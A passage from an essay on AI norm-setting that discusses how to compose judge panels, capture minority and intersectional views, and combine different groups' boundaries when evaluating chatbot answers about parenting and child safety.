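These tests can give different results with different judges. A panel drawn from the people who write most of the messages about discipline would be mostly parents. Recruiting children in danger to judge prompt 4 would be hard to justify, but adults who grew up in violent homes and people who work in child protection could help represent them. Experts should settle factual questions. A pharmacist can say whether an answer about ibuprofen is safe but has no special authority on whether a parent may hide a tablet in yogurt.

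A small panel will often leave out minority views. If 10% of the public hold a view, a random panel of ten has a 35% chance of including no one who holds it. A random panel needs 29 judges to have a 95% chance of including at least one person who does.

Balancing a panel on one demographic trait at a time isn't enough, because a panel with the right number of women and the right number of Black members could still include no Black women. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyzed safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, each rated by 60 to 104 people, and found strong effects for combinations of race or ethnicity with gender.

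Demographics may also be a poor guide to moral outlook. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) found no significant relationship between annotators' traits and their scores on five moral concerns, so the researchers clustered the annotators by those scores. But clusters of people can be as arbitrary as clusters of prompts, and taxometric studies of personality make sharp moral types unlikely. A developer could use the scores directly instead of clustering the annotators.

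### When groups would draw different boundaries

Groups that disagree about right and wrong may still notice the same features of a situation. In *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, 25 people from Tehran rated 150 everyday scenarios. Their ratings mostly followed the same dimensions found in earlier American research, including intention and whether someone had violated a norm. The sample is small, and people who notice the same features can still weigh them differently. But if the pattern holds more widely, groups that want different norms may still be able to agree on many boundaries.

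When groups want different boundaries, the developer can often combine them. For children who refuse medication, one group might want to separate teenagers from younger children, while another wants to separate serious illnesses from mild ones. Using both distinctions gives four clusters, and a group that sees no difference between two of them can write the same norm for both. But three groups with ten clusters each could produce up to 1,000 combinations, so the developer should add a boundary only where it changes some group's norm.

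Combining different groups' boundaries isn't neutral when people object to the distinction itself. If one group wanted stricter curfews for girls than for boys, putting prompts about girls and boys in separate clusters would make it easy to treat children differently even when they are alike in the ways that matter. The people who want that boundary should have to give a reason that both daughters and sons could accept.

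Even when people agree on the boundaries, a high average fit can hide a group's objection to the norm. If the fit is 0.95 among 80% of people and 0.40 among the rest, the average is 0.84. The developer should report the fit for each group and consider how much harm a mistake could do. In the case of the tablet in the yogurt, the model could explain both views and leave the decision to the parent. In the case of the locked room, the developer has good reason to choose the more protective norm even if some parents object, because wrongly choosing the less protective one could leave a child in danger.
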